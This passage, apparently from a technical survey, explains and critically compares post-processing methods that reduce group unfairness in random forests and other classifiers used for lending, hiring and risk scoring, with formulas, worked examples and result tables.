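The numerator of the bias score measures how much a refusal would narrow A's lead, and the denominator is the expected loss of accuracy. The score changes sign for refused applicants. The lender reverses every decision whose score exceeds a cut-off. If the groups are equally large, an applicant with a 90% chance of belonging to A gets a score of 16 if p is 0.55 but only 4 if p is 0.7, so the lender reverses the less certain approval first.

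Rearranging the formula gives LinearPost's weighted threshold, so for demographic parity the two methods produce the same kind of rule but fit it differently. Chen and colleagues choose the cut-off on validation records with real group labels and outcomes. A poor group estimate therefore mainly reduces accuracy, while the gap can miss its target because of chance in the validation sample. With n validation records, that error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), which is still about 0.08 for 1,056 records.

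The validation set for COMPAS, the Florida rearrest data, had exactly that many records. On test data, the gap (the larger of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates) was well above the target, and a competing method that used each person's actual race performed better. Results were much stronger on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, where a neural network predicted labels such as "big nose" and the sensitive attribute was sex. All figures are percentages.

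| Method | Big nose: accuracy | Big nose: gap | Attractive: accuracy | Attractive: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.1 | 44.9 | 81.9 | 23.8 |
| Bias scores, limit of 5 | 83.3 | 4.3 | 80.1 | 2.2 |
| Bias scores, limit of 1 | 83.2 | 1.7 | 79.3 | 4.0 |
| Hardt and colleagues' correction | 78.2 | 0.5 | 71.7 | 3.8 |
| Trained for fairness | 82.9 | 5.0 | 79.1 | 6.5 |

The correction by Hardt and colleagues looks poor partly because it had to equalise error rates exactly. Cruz and Hardt warn against such unequal comparisons. A person's sex can usually be inferred from a photograph, whereas a loan file may contain little information about race. For "attractive", tightening the limit from 5 to 1 widened the gap on new photographs.

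### Rescaling the score

Two other methods leave the threshold alone and change the score. Both multiply its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a factor that depends on the applicant's inputs. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, write the result as

corrected score = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α).

A score of 0.7 becomes 0.84 with α = 2, 0.60 with α = ½ and 0.30 with α = −1. A score of exactly 0.5 doesn't change. A positive α can move other scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it, so a lender that approves at 0.5 will see a decision change only where α is negative.

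A small decision tree, the α-tree, supplies the factor. Its leaves hold values of α instead of predictions. The lender grows it from records with scores, inputs, groups and outcomes:

1. Split the records by group, so that helping one group doesn't harm another.
2. Within the group that most needs help, repeatedly split the largest leaf where this best separates records on which the base model was right from those on which it was wrong.
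3. Set α in each leaf according to how well the log-odds agree with the outcomes there. It is positive where the scores point the right way, near zero where they carry no information and negative where they mislead.

In a toy hiring problem, every applicant has a 70% chance of being hired, but age and a meaningless input affect the black box's scores. The wrapper lowers the log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) in the worse-treated age group from 1.09 to 0.62, where the lowest possible value is 0.61. For equal opportunity, the algorithm uses raised targets for the group with the lowest true positive rate.

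The first step splits applicants by group, so it needs each applicant's group. Soen and colleagues suggest replacing that split with a decision tree that predicts the group from the other inputs, then treating the predicted groups as the real ones. Treating the predicted groups equally can still leave a gap between the real groups, as in the district example, where equal treatment of north and south left a gap of 16 points between A and B.

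Their main test used a random forest of 50 shallow trees to predict income in California, with people under and over 25 as the groups. The wrapper had access to each person's actual age group. For equal opportunity, its cautious version reached a smaller gap than the correction by Hardt and colleagues but was generally less accurate. A version that made larger changes failed to reach comparable fairness. For demographic parity, accuracy fell substantially. The method also failed in some tests on the small German credit data set. Because log-odds are infinite when a forest's score is 0 or 1, the researchers clipped all scores to between 0.27 and 0.73 beforehand. A lender that needs an 82% chance of repayment to break even could not apply its usual cut-off to such scores.

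Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, use the same multiplication in a method called RBMD, but a neural network supplies the factor, r(x). They want to change few decisions, because experts may already have reviewed the existing ones. Insurers, for instance, check that prices are justifiable and won't drive customers away. Training minimises

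prediction error − λ₁ × adversary's error + λ₂ × (r(x) − 1)²,

where the adversary is another network that tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the corrected score. The better the correction hides the group, the larger the adversary's error. The last term keeps r near 1, which leaves the score as it was. Reversing a decision at 0.5 requires a negative r, so each reversal incurs a penalty of more than 1 before weighting. Reversing a score of 0.51 costs the same under this term as reversing 0.95, and only the prediction error favours the doubtful case.

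On law school data, RBMD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than LinearPost, and on COMPAS the two tied. A version of LinearPost that was given each person's race beat RBMD on both data sets. At similar accuracy and fairness, RBMD consistently changed fewer decisions than the other methods. The base model in these tests was a logistic regression. RBMD also depends on its adversary network, and if that network is too weak or trains badly, the scores may still reveal a person's group even when the network can't predict it. Xian and Zhao report that adversarial training is unstable because the two networks have conflicting objectives.

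### Adding to the score or blending it

Researchers have designed hundreds of fairness penalties for use during training, most of which a lender can't apply to a finished forest. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, turn any such penalty into a post-hoc correction. They add a term T(x), usually a linear function of the inputs, to the base model's log-odds or numerical prediction and choose T to minimise

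average change in the predictions + λ × fairness penalty.

The lender can compute the change from unlabelled applications and needs group labels only for the penalty. For linear and logistic regression, this objective differs from the one used in training for fairness only by a constant, so both have the same solutions. The proof doesn't cover random forests, but Ţifrea and colleagues corrected forests for equalized odds on four data sets and compared the results with FairProjection, a 2022 post-hoc method.

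| Data | Reduction in the gap relative to FairProjection |
|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 53% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 37% |
| HSLS (US high-school students) | 32% |
| ENEM (Brazilian school exam) | 50% |

These are selected points, where the method raised prediction error by no more than 2%. Tracing the trade-off between error and fairness on the Adult data took 11.7 minutes, compared with 85.4 minutes for a neural network trained with the same penalty.

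The approach suits a lender that has group labels for only a small audit sample. When few Adult records had group labels, training for fairness did only slightly better than a crude baseline that replaces random predictions with the favourable outcome. The added correction kept its error low because the base model had already learned to predict from all the data, and only T depended on the group labels. The correction can also handle a numerical attribute such as age without dividing people into groups.

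With a large enough T, the correction can push a score anywhere. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, limit it by blending the forest with a much simpler model:

corrected score = a(x) × forest's score + (1 − a(x)) × simple model's score.

The corrected score is a weighted average of the forest's score and a simple model's score, so it always lies between the two. The forest's weight, a(x), is between 0 and 1 and can vary with the inputs or be the same for everyone. If the forest gives 0.8, the simple model gives 0.5 and the weight is 0.6, the result is 0.68. The simple model uses as few inputs as possible, chosen to keep its own gap between groups small. It uses only years of education for the Adult data and only the seriousness of the charge for COMPAS. Zhao and Ng caution that such inputs can still be proxies for group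 membership. The fitting objective is the one from FRAPPÉ.

They compared the blend with three established methods on forests of 100 trees, with sex as the sensitive attribute. A tick means at least one version of the blend was no worse on accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds, and better on at least one.

| Data | Reject-option classification | Calibrated equalized odds | Reductions (training-time) |
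|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| COMPAS | – | – | – |
| German credit | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Credit card default | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The seven ticks out of twelve are weaker evidence for blending than they appear. Zhao and Ng tried four versions of the blend, each at six or more strengths, but tested every rival at a single setting, so the blend had many more chances to win. The German test set also has only 200 people. Neither blending nor FRAPPÉ was consistently better than the other. With forests that predict numbers, the blend cut the gap in law students' predicted grades from about 0.027 to 0.01 with a modest increase in error, but the version with varying weights did not improve the results for insurance charges.

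### Treating people by proxy

In the district example, a fifth of group B lives in the north. The correction is meant to help B, but it raises the score these people need from 0.5 to 0.67, and about 4% of B lose a loan as a result. An equal share of A gains a loan because they live in the south.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, raise this objection against all methods that use s in fitting but not in prediction. They simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and the men had more of it. A model constrained to hire men and women at similar rates did so by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and hired some long-haired men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) recounts their experiment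 with graduate admissions, in which the proxy was an applicant's field. The model favoured human-computer interaction, which more women had chosen, over machine learning.

The method also gives lenders a bad incentive to collect inputs whose only use is to reveal the group. Hair length, for example, doesn't predict performance, but adding it lets the model meet the constraint with less loss of accuracy. If the inputs reveal the group completely, the correction can reproduce any group-specific rule, and Lipton and colleagues argue that the law should treat it as no less suspect than an explicit one. They prefer explicit thresholds for each group, which are at least as accurate for the same approval rates. With these thresholds, no one is rejected while a lower-scoring member of the same group is approved, and it is possible to leave every member of the disadvantaged group no worse off.

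Xian and Zhao, like Chen and colleagues, have a partial reply. They prove that, given accurate estimates, their rules make the fewest errors of any rule that meets the criterion without seeing s. On that view, the use of proxies results from demanding equal rates while withholding the group, rather than from a defect in a particular algorithm. This defends the method's efficiency but doesn't address the harm to the short-haired woman who lost the job.

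A correction can still track group membership without explicitly guessing it. Ţifrea and colleagues consider inferring people's attributes undesirable, and FRAPPÉ has no step that does so. But they found that its correction term correlated with sex, as expected for a term trained to offset differences by sex. Among people of the same sex, it also varied with marital status and family relationship, which help predict income.

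Thresholds set openly by group are fairer to individuals within each group, so a lender that may lawfully use them has little reason to prefer a proxy correction. Where the law forbids them, the lender has to compare the proxy correction with leaving the gap in place. It can at least use the labelled sample to count how many members of the disadvantaged group the correction would harm.

### Correcting errors within subgroups

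A forest may also serve a group badly by being wrong about it. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, cite commercial systems that identified gender from photographs with about 90% accuracy overall, while accuracy for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men differed by as much as 34 percentage points. Their remedy searches for subgroups in which the base model errs systematically. A model is *multiaccurate* if, for every test c in a chosen collection,

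average of c(x) × (prediction − outcome) ≤ tolerance.

If c is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the test detects predictions that are too high for that subgroup. Using −c instead detects predictions that are too low. The collection can include every combination of up to four characteristics, so it can cover young black women in a particular occupation as well as women in general.

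The correction proceeds in rounds:

1. Divide the labelled records according to whether the base model's score is above 0.5.
2. Fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the current errors, both overall and within each half.
3. If the simple model finds a pattern larger than the tolerance, move the scores in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat with fresh records until it finds none.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the base model was already accurate for a subgroup the auditor can identify, the correction can't reduce that accuracy much. In tests on photographs, simulated diagnoses and income data, the correction improved accuracy for minority groups and overall. It did so even when fitted without group labels, provided that other inputs correlated with group membership. With too many rounds or too flexible an auditor, the correction starts to fit noise in the sample.

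Making scores more accurate can widen the gap between groups. In the lending example at the start, 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and the forest's scores averaged 0.75 and 0.55. A correction that makes the averages accurate moves them to 0.80 and 0.50, which widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.30. This kind of correction would move a lender further from equal approval rates, but it would help a lender whose forest underrates creditworthy people in some overlooked subgroup.

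The test can still miss errors in small subgroups because it averages over the whole population. If the forest's scores are 0.20 too low for a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants, the measured violation is only 0.004. A lender that wants to protect groups of that size has to set a very small tolerance, and then needs many more labelled records to tell a real error from chance.

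## Editing the trees of a trained forest

A bank that trained its own forest can correct it by looking up who reaches each leaf and changing what the leaf predicts. The result is still a forest and runs on the same software, without a second model. A lender that only receives scores through a vendor's interface can't do this, because these methods need access to every split and leaf.

### Relabelling the leaves of one tree

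The idea of editing a finished tree to make it fairer goes back to *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010). The paper proposed *leaf relabelling*, which changes the predictions of some of the tree's leaves. It also proposed growing fairer trees by choosing splits that separate high earners from low earners without also separating men from women.

Relabelling mattered more than fair splits. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) report that an ordinary tree was right 86.0% of the time on the Adult income data. The share of men it classed as high earners was 16.7 percentage points above the share of women, although it didn't use sex to predict. Fair splits alone barely reduced this gap. Relabelling brought it to zero and kept accuracy reasonably high.

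Flipping a leaf's label goes against the majority of its training records, so it loses accuracy on them:

accuracy lost = |favourable outcomes − unfavourable outcomes in the leaf| / all records.

The effect of flipping a leaf's label depends on the share of each group that ends up in the leaf. If a leaf with a favourable label contains 30% of all men and 10% of all women, flipping it narrows the gap by 20 points. If the label is unfavourable, flipping it widens the gap by 20 points. The owner first flips the leaf that narrows the gap most per point of accuracy lost, and continues until the gap falls below a chosen limit, ε.

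Kamiran and colleagues illustrate this with five men and five women, whom a tree sorts into three leaves.

| Leaf | Men | Women | Predicted income | Accuracy lost by flipping | Gap closed by flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 3 | 3 | High | 40 points | 0 points |
| Non-native with a university degree | 1 | 0 | High | 10 points | 20 points |
| Non-native without one | 1 | 2 | Low | 30 points | 20 points |

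The tree predicts a high income for four of the five men and three of the five women, a gap of 20 points. Flipping the second leaf closes the gap completely and adds only one error. (The chapter gives 10 points in the last column for the second and third leaves, but its own data give 20.)

After the flip, the tree predicts a high income for every native and a low income for everyone else. It now treats men and women equally but sorts people purely by ethnicity. Relabelling protects only the attribute the owner measures. Kamiran and colleagues similarly warn that cleaning the training data to remove discrimination by sex may introduce discrimination by age.

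Taking the best ratio first doesn't always give the cheapest set of flips. Suppose the owner has to close 10 points of gap and can choose among three leaves:

- Leaf 1 closes 8 points and loses 1 point of accuracy.
- Leaf 2 closes 10 points and loses 2.
- Leaf 3 closes 3 points and loses 1.

The rule picks leaf 1, then leaf 2, and loses 3 points of accuracy, although leaf 2 alone would have been enough. *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (2019) instead uses dynamic programming to find an approximately best combination. It also lets the owner restrict flips to one direction. A bank could then turn refusals into approvals but never the reverse, though this restriction might prevent it from reaching its target.

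### From one tree to a forest

Flipping a leaf in a forest changes only one tree's vote. If 70 of 100 trees approve an applicant, about 20 of them have to change their votes to reverse the forest's decision. Many flips therefore change no decisions, and then one more can reverse the decisions for a group of people whose votes were nearly tied.

Making every tree fair doesn't guarantee a fair forest either. Suppose three trees each approve two of the three applicants in each group. In group A, each tree turns down a different person, so everyone gets two votes and the forest approves all three. In group B, all three trees turn down the same person, so the forest approves only two. The forest's approval rates for the two groups differ by 33 points, even though each tree approves both groups at the same rate.

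Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando (2022), in *EiFFFeL*, extend leaf relabelling to forests and check the forest's overall gap after each change. They score leaves by the same ratio as Kamiran and colleagues. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign and, taken literally, would pick the leaves that widen the gap, but the accompanying text describes the rule correctly.) Both variants of their method start with the tree that has the largest gap of its own:

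- The tree-based variant flips every leaf in that tree that would narrow the tree's gap, then moves on to the next tree.
- The leaf-based variant flips only the best leaf, then checks the forest and chooses again.

Both stop when the forest's gap is at most ε, when accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount α, or when no leaves remain to flip. The method needs group labels only to choose the flips. Afterwards, the bank can score new applicants without knowing their group, as long as no tree splits on the sensitive attribute s.

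Abebe and colleagues tested both variants on forests for three data sets, with sex, age (under 25 or not) and race as the sensitive attributes. They set no limit on the loss of accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy on the test data, followed by the remaining gap in favourable predictions.

| | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forest | 0.85 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.30 |
| Tree-based, ε = 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.09 |
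| Leaf-based, ε = 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.08 | 0.81 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.09 |
| Tree-based, ε = 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.01 |
| Leaf-based, ε = 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.03 | 0.64 / 0.04 |
| Equalized-odds correction | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.25 |

On the Adult data, the leaf-based variant removed the whole gap and lost four points of accuracy. Predicting a low income for everyone would also remove the gap, with an accuracy of about 0.76. When Abebe and colleagues set α to one point, the leaf-based variant still cut the gap from 0.20 to 0.08. Closing the remaining 0.08 lowered accuracy by three more points.

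The tree-based variant failed badly on COMPAS at the strictest target. Its accuracy was 0.44, which is worse than tossing a coin. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone would have closed the gap and been right more than half the time. The variant probably failed because it flips every favourable leaf in which the advantaged group is overrepresented, and every unfavourable leaf in which the disadvantaged group is. The flipped tree then gives a favourable prediction wherever the disadvantaged group is overrepresented, whatever the outcomes in that leaf, so after enough flips the forest sorts people by group.

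The last row is weak evidence about which method is better, because that correction is designed to equalise error rates while keeping scores calibrated, and the comparison here uses the gap in favourable predictions. The correction still cut that gap to 0.04 on the Bank data without losing accuracy, and neither variant came close to that combination. A better comparison would have been with group thresholds chosen for demographic parity, which Abebe and colleagues didn't test.

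Abebe and colleagues also tested a forest built only from randomly grown trees with small gaps. At its strictest setting, it had an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.02 on the Adult data, worse than either variant of leaf flipping. Growing the trees with fair splits before flipping their leaves helped only on COMPAS, and they generally advise against it. They attribute this to ordinary training producing a more varied set of trees whose leaves can then be flipped.

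Some gaps in the table exceed their target because the algorithm chooses its flips on the training data, where a forest behaves differently than it does on new records.

### Shifting leaf values

When a forest predicts a number, such as a salary, its owner can slightly adjust the leaf values instead of flipping labels. *A General Framework for Fair Regression* (Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula that makes the mean gap exactly zero on the records used for the correction.

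Let y_j be the value that leaf j predicts, and let z_j be the share of group A in that leaf minus the share of group B. The tree's mean gap is then Σ z_j y_j. The owner looks for new values v_j that stay as close as possible to the old ones but have no gap:

minimise Σ (v_j − y_j)², subject to Σ z_j v_j = 0.

At the minimum, each leaf moves in proportion to its imbalance, so v_j = y_j − λz_j for some number λ. Putting this into the constraint gives λ = Σ z_i y_i / Σ z_i², and therefore

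v_j = y_j − z_j × (Σ z_i y_i) / (Σ z_i²).

The formula in the paper has a plus sign where this one has a minus, but the paper's derivation leads to the minus.

A tree with four leaves shows the effect.

| Leaf | Share of A | Share of B | z | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 2 | 6 |

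The old averages are 7.4 for A and 5.0 for B, a gap of 2.4. The sum Σ z_i² is 0.18, so λ is 2.4/0.18 = 13.3. Leaves 1 and 4 each move by 0.3 × 13.3 = 4, and both groups then average 6.2. With a plus sign in the update, the gap would have doubled to 4.8.

The correction also changes the ranking. Leaf 1, which had the highest prediction, now ties with leaf 4, which had the lowest. Leaf 4 has also overtaken leaf 3. For the tenth of group B in leaf 1, the prediction falls from 10 to 6 because most people in that leaf belong to group A. Lipton and colleagues found the same kind of harm in other corrections that work without knowing each person's group. Fitzsimons and colleagues acknowledge that qualified people can lose out this way.

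The amount of change depends on how closely the leaf values follow the imbalance between the groups. Fitzsimons and colleagues prove that the average squared change is at most 1/L of the variance in leaf values, where L is the number of leaves. For four leaves that would be 25%, but in the example it is 80%, because the proof averages over all possible leaf values and so assumes they have no link to the imbalance. A forest that needs correcting usually has such a link, so its owner can't rely much on the bound.

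### From corrected trees to a corrected forest

A regression forest averages its trees, so a group's average prediction from the forest is the average, over all trees, of its average prediction from each tree. It follows that

forest's mean gap = average of the trees' mean gaps.

If every corrected tree has a mean gap of zero, so does a forest that averages their predictions. The same holds for boosted trees, because their predictions are added together and so are their gaps. It doesn't hold for majority votes, as the example with three trees shows. For new people, the gap stays at zero only if each group is spread over the leaves as it was in the records used for the correction.

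Fitzsimons and colleagues tested the method on a forest of 20 trees trained to imitate the COMPAS risk score on a scale from 0 to 10. On held-out data, the average predictions changed as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African American defendants | 4.82 | 4.41 |
| Other defendants | 3.26 | 4.41 |

The two groups now have equal mean scores, but their score distributions are still quite different, so applying a cut-off can still lead to unequal decisions, as it can with Johnson and colleagues' substantive correction.

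The average score rose by 1.15 points for the other defendants and fell by only 0.41 for African Americans. Because the two groups are about equally large in these records, the overall average risk score went up. The formula doesn't keep the overall average fixed. In the four-leaf example, if A made up 80% of the population, the overall average would fall from 6.92 to 6.2. The model's owner can restore it by adding the same amount to every prediction, which leaves the gap between the groups at zero.

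The method can also equalise several groups at once, with one set of imbalances for each condition. Fitzsimons and colleagues used this to predict the salaries of Illinois state employees, requiring equal average predictions for men and women, for veterans and non-veterans, and for all four combinations. The typical error rose by about 6%, from $12,086 to $12,772. They had to guess each employee's sex from their first name, so the averages may be less equal when employees are grouped by their actual sex.

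The guarantee is weaker for yes-or-no outcomes because the formula can move a leaf's probability below 0 or above 1, and moving it back into range can restore part of the gap.

### Repair with a constraint solver

*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) treats an unfair forest as a faulty computer program. Its tool, FairRepair, uses an SMT solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The forest's owner chooses a number c and requires every group's approval rate to be at least c times every other group's. Setting c to 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule.

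For a single tree, FairRepair works as follows:

1. Divide each leaf by group, so that men and women in the same leaf can receive different labels.
2. Calculate the approval rates that would satisfy the rule with the fewest changed decisions.
3. Ask the solver for a set of labels that satisfies the rule and changes at most α times that minimum, flipping as few leaves as possible.
4. If none exists, split a leaf on another input and try again. If no split helps, allow more changes.

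On the Adult records, a tree predicted a high income for 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. Men make up two thirds of the records, so the way to reach a ratio of 0.8 between the women's rate and the men's that changes the fewest predictions, about 4.5% of them, is to leave the men's rate alone and raise the women's to 24.8%. In such data, the tool tends to raise the disadvantaged group's rate rather than lower the other group's only because the disadvantaged group is smaller.

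At c = 0.95, the final rates were 30.9% for men and 29.3% for women, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 90.5%. That loss is almost as large as the share of predictions that must have changed, about 6%. The starting accuracy is far above the 86% that Kamiran and colleagues' tree reached on new Adult records, which suggests that the test used largely memorised training data. On such data, nearly every changed prediction becomes an error. With race as the sensitive attribute, accuracy fell only to 94.8%.

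In a forest, the solver chooses the leaf labels of all the trees together and requires the majority vote to satisfy the rule. This avoids the main weakness of scoring leaves tree by tree. If no set of labels works, the tool looks at people who share a leaf in every tree. To reverse the forest's decision about them, it adds a new path for them to just enough trees to change the majority. The trees had about 30,000 paths each, and these repairs added fewer than 1,400.

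The method takes much longer than flipping leaves by a score. On the Adult data, it repaired a single tree in less than five minutes, a forest of 30 trees in about 30 minutes, and one of 100 trees in up to 90 minutes. A bank that repairs its forest once a year could easily accept these times.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the solver is complete, FairRepair always finds a repair that changes at most α times as many decisions as the best possible repair. This guarantee covers only the records supplied to the tool, and the software leaves out groups with fewer than ten records. The proof also doesn't establish that a repaired forest is legal to use. The forest can give men and women in the same leaf different labels, so it has to use each applicant's sex explicitly.

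### Random detours through the trees

Cohen-Inger, Rokach and colleagues (2025), in *FairTTTS*, leave the trees as they are and change how people move through them. They adapt a technique designed to protect trees against inputs that someone has altered to fool the model. The software sends each person through a tree 100 times, and at every split there is a small chance that the person takes the wrong branch:

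chance of a detour = 0.1 − (distance from the cut-off / largest distance in the tree),

or zero if this is negative. Someone whose income is just below the cut-off may take the branch for higher incomes on some runs, while someone far below it never does. The share of runs that end in a favourable leaf becomes the person's score.

The fairness adjustment applies only at splits on s. If a member of the disadvantaged group is heading for the unfavourable class, the software multiplies the chance of a detour by nine, up to one half. Suppose a woman reaches a split on sex, where the women's branch would approve her in 30% of runs and the men's branch in 60%. With a detour in half the runs, her score is 45%. For her, this is the same as averaging over s with equal weights, but a man at the same split gets no adjustment. The distance rule also can't identify doubtful cases at this split, because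 all women are equally far from a cut-off between two values.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues compared FairTTTS with group thresholds like those Hardt and colleagues proposed, in eight experiments with random forests on seven data sets. They measured the equalized-odds gap as the average of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates. On average, FairTTTS reduced this gap by 20.96% and raised accuracy by 0.55%, while group thresholds reduced the gap by 18.78% and lowered accuracy by 0.42%.

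| Equalized-odds gap | Forest alone | Group thresholds | FairTTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Adult, sex | 0.079 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| Bank, age | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.203 | 0.051 | 0.187 |
| German credit, sex | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Diabetes, age | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Intensive-care deaths, sex | 0.153 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
| Recruitment, sex | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
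| Average | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.080 |

FairTTTS left a smaller gap than group thresholds in seven of the eight experiments, but in most of them the difference was much smaller than the variation between test runs. In the one experiment with a very large uncorrected gap, group thresholds removed three quarters of it and FairTTTS removed less than a tenth. Group thresholds therefore left the smaller gap on average, although FairTTTS had the larger average percentage reduction.

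The gain in accuracy also depends on COMPAS, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.5%. Across the other seven experiments, accuracy fell slightly on average. Some of the improvement probably comes from the random detours, which reduce overfitting in trees grown too deep, and not from favouring one group.

In the COMPAS experiment, the group that the method treated as disadvantaged received the "favourable" prediction 1.59 times as often as the other group before editing and 1.64 times as often afterwards. This suggests that either the groups or the outcomes were reversed. The ratio of favourable predictions between the groups moved closer to 1 in five of the eight experiments.

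Scoring the Adult data took 52 seconds (1.6 milliseconds per person) instead of 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters for loan decisions. Randomness could matter more, because with 100 runs through a single tree, a score near 0.5 typically varies by about 0.05 from one calculation to the next. An applicant who passed could therefore fail if the score were recalculated. Averaging over many trees makes this much rarer.

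FairTTTS requires each applicant's group, and its fairness adjustment requires trees that split on the protected attribute s. A forest trained without s has no such splits, and one trained with it may have few. If a bank's forest rejects applicants because of where they live, FairTTTS occasionally sends applicants down the other branch at a split, but it does this in the same way for both groups and leaves most of the effect of address in place.

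## Which data the correction is fitted on

Every correction learns its thresholds, coefficients or leaf labels from a set of records. The records used to train the forest are usually the wrong choice, even though they already contain the outcomes, because a random forest scores the people it was trained on very differently from anyone else. A correction fitted to those records can therefore widen the gap between groups among new applicants.

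### Why forests are the hardest case

A fully grown tree keeps splitting until nearly every leaf contains training records with only one outcome. When a record from the tree's own sample passes through again, the tree returns the outcome it memorised. Each record is missing from the samples of about 36.8% of the trees, as *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024) notes, so the other 63.2% have memorised it. Let q be the average prediction of the trees that never saw the record, which is roughly the score a similar new applicant would get. The whole forest then gives the training record a score of

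0.632 + 0.368q if the person repaid

0.368q if the person defaulted.

A new applicant with q = 0.6 scores 0.60. The same person in the training data scores 0.85 if they repaid and 0.22 if they defaulted. Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest had an AUC of 0.94 on its training records and 0.60 when only trees not trained on a record scored it.

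In the training data, everyone who repaid scores above 0.63 and everyone who defaulted scores below 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors in either group, so a correction for equal opportunity or equalized odds has nothing to correct. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the Adult income data. A forest combined with a training-time fairness method had no gap in true positive rates on its training records and a gap of 7.5 points on new ones. Group thresholds chosen on separate records left a gap of 3.3 points, with the same 86% accuracy. The method changed along with the data, so the choice of data may not explain the whole improvement.

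Corrections for demographic parity tend to overcorrect instead. In the earlier threshold example, scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, so 60% of A and 40% of B repay. The lender wants to approve half of each group.

| Thresholds | A | B | New applicants approved in A | New applicants approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
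| Fitted on scores for new people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| Fitted on training scores | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25.4% | 74.6% |

To get from 60% to 50% in the training data, the lender has to refuse a sixth of the people in A who repaid. Because their scores are all inflated, the lender has to raise the threshold to 0.80, which few new applicants reach. The opposite happens in B. The gap goes from 25 points in favour of A to 49 points in favour of B.

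Models that can't memorise individual records have much less of this problem. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit whose ThresholdOptimizer implements the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. Fairlearn's *Binary Classification on COMPAS dataset* fits a logistic regression and its thresholds on the same training records. On test data, the gap in true positive rates between African American and white defendants still fell from 24 percentage points to 3.

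### Narla's eight evaluations

Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer to logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, and also chose the thresholds on the training data. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions, before and after a correction for demographic parity.

| Evaluation | Records | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
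|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 6,172 | Race | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Folktables (income) | 100,000 | Race | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Law school | 18,692 | Race | 0.329 → 0.011 | – | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Law school, race not an input | 18,692 | Race | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| Lending Club (default) | 100,000 | Income band | 0.018 → 0.019 | – | 0.024 → 0.018 |
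| Farm loans (default) | 15,845 | Business type | 0.005 → 0.016 | – | 0.009 → 0.031 |
| MEPS (use of health care) | 15,830 | Race | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Pupils' maths results | 395 | Sex | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |

The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially below 0.05. Narla therefore advises measuring the gap before deciding whether to correct it.

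That is sensible advice, but the evidence of harm to nearly fair models is weak. One of the three gaps rose only from 0.018 to 0.019, and all three stayed far below the usual limit of 0.1. The cases come from only two data sets, neither of which groups people by race or sex. A gap close to zero also cannot fall much, so chance alone will often raise it.

The forest did badly on the health and school data, where it had classified 99.6% and 100% of its training records correctly. Narla then repeated both tests, choosing the thresholds on a quarter of the training data that the models had not used. The forest's gap fell from 0.086 to 0.037 on the health data and from 0.235 to 0.007 on the school data. The other two models improved less than before on both datasets.

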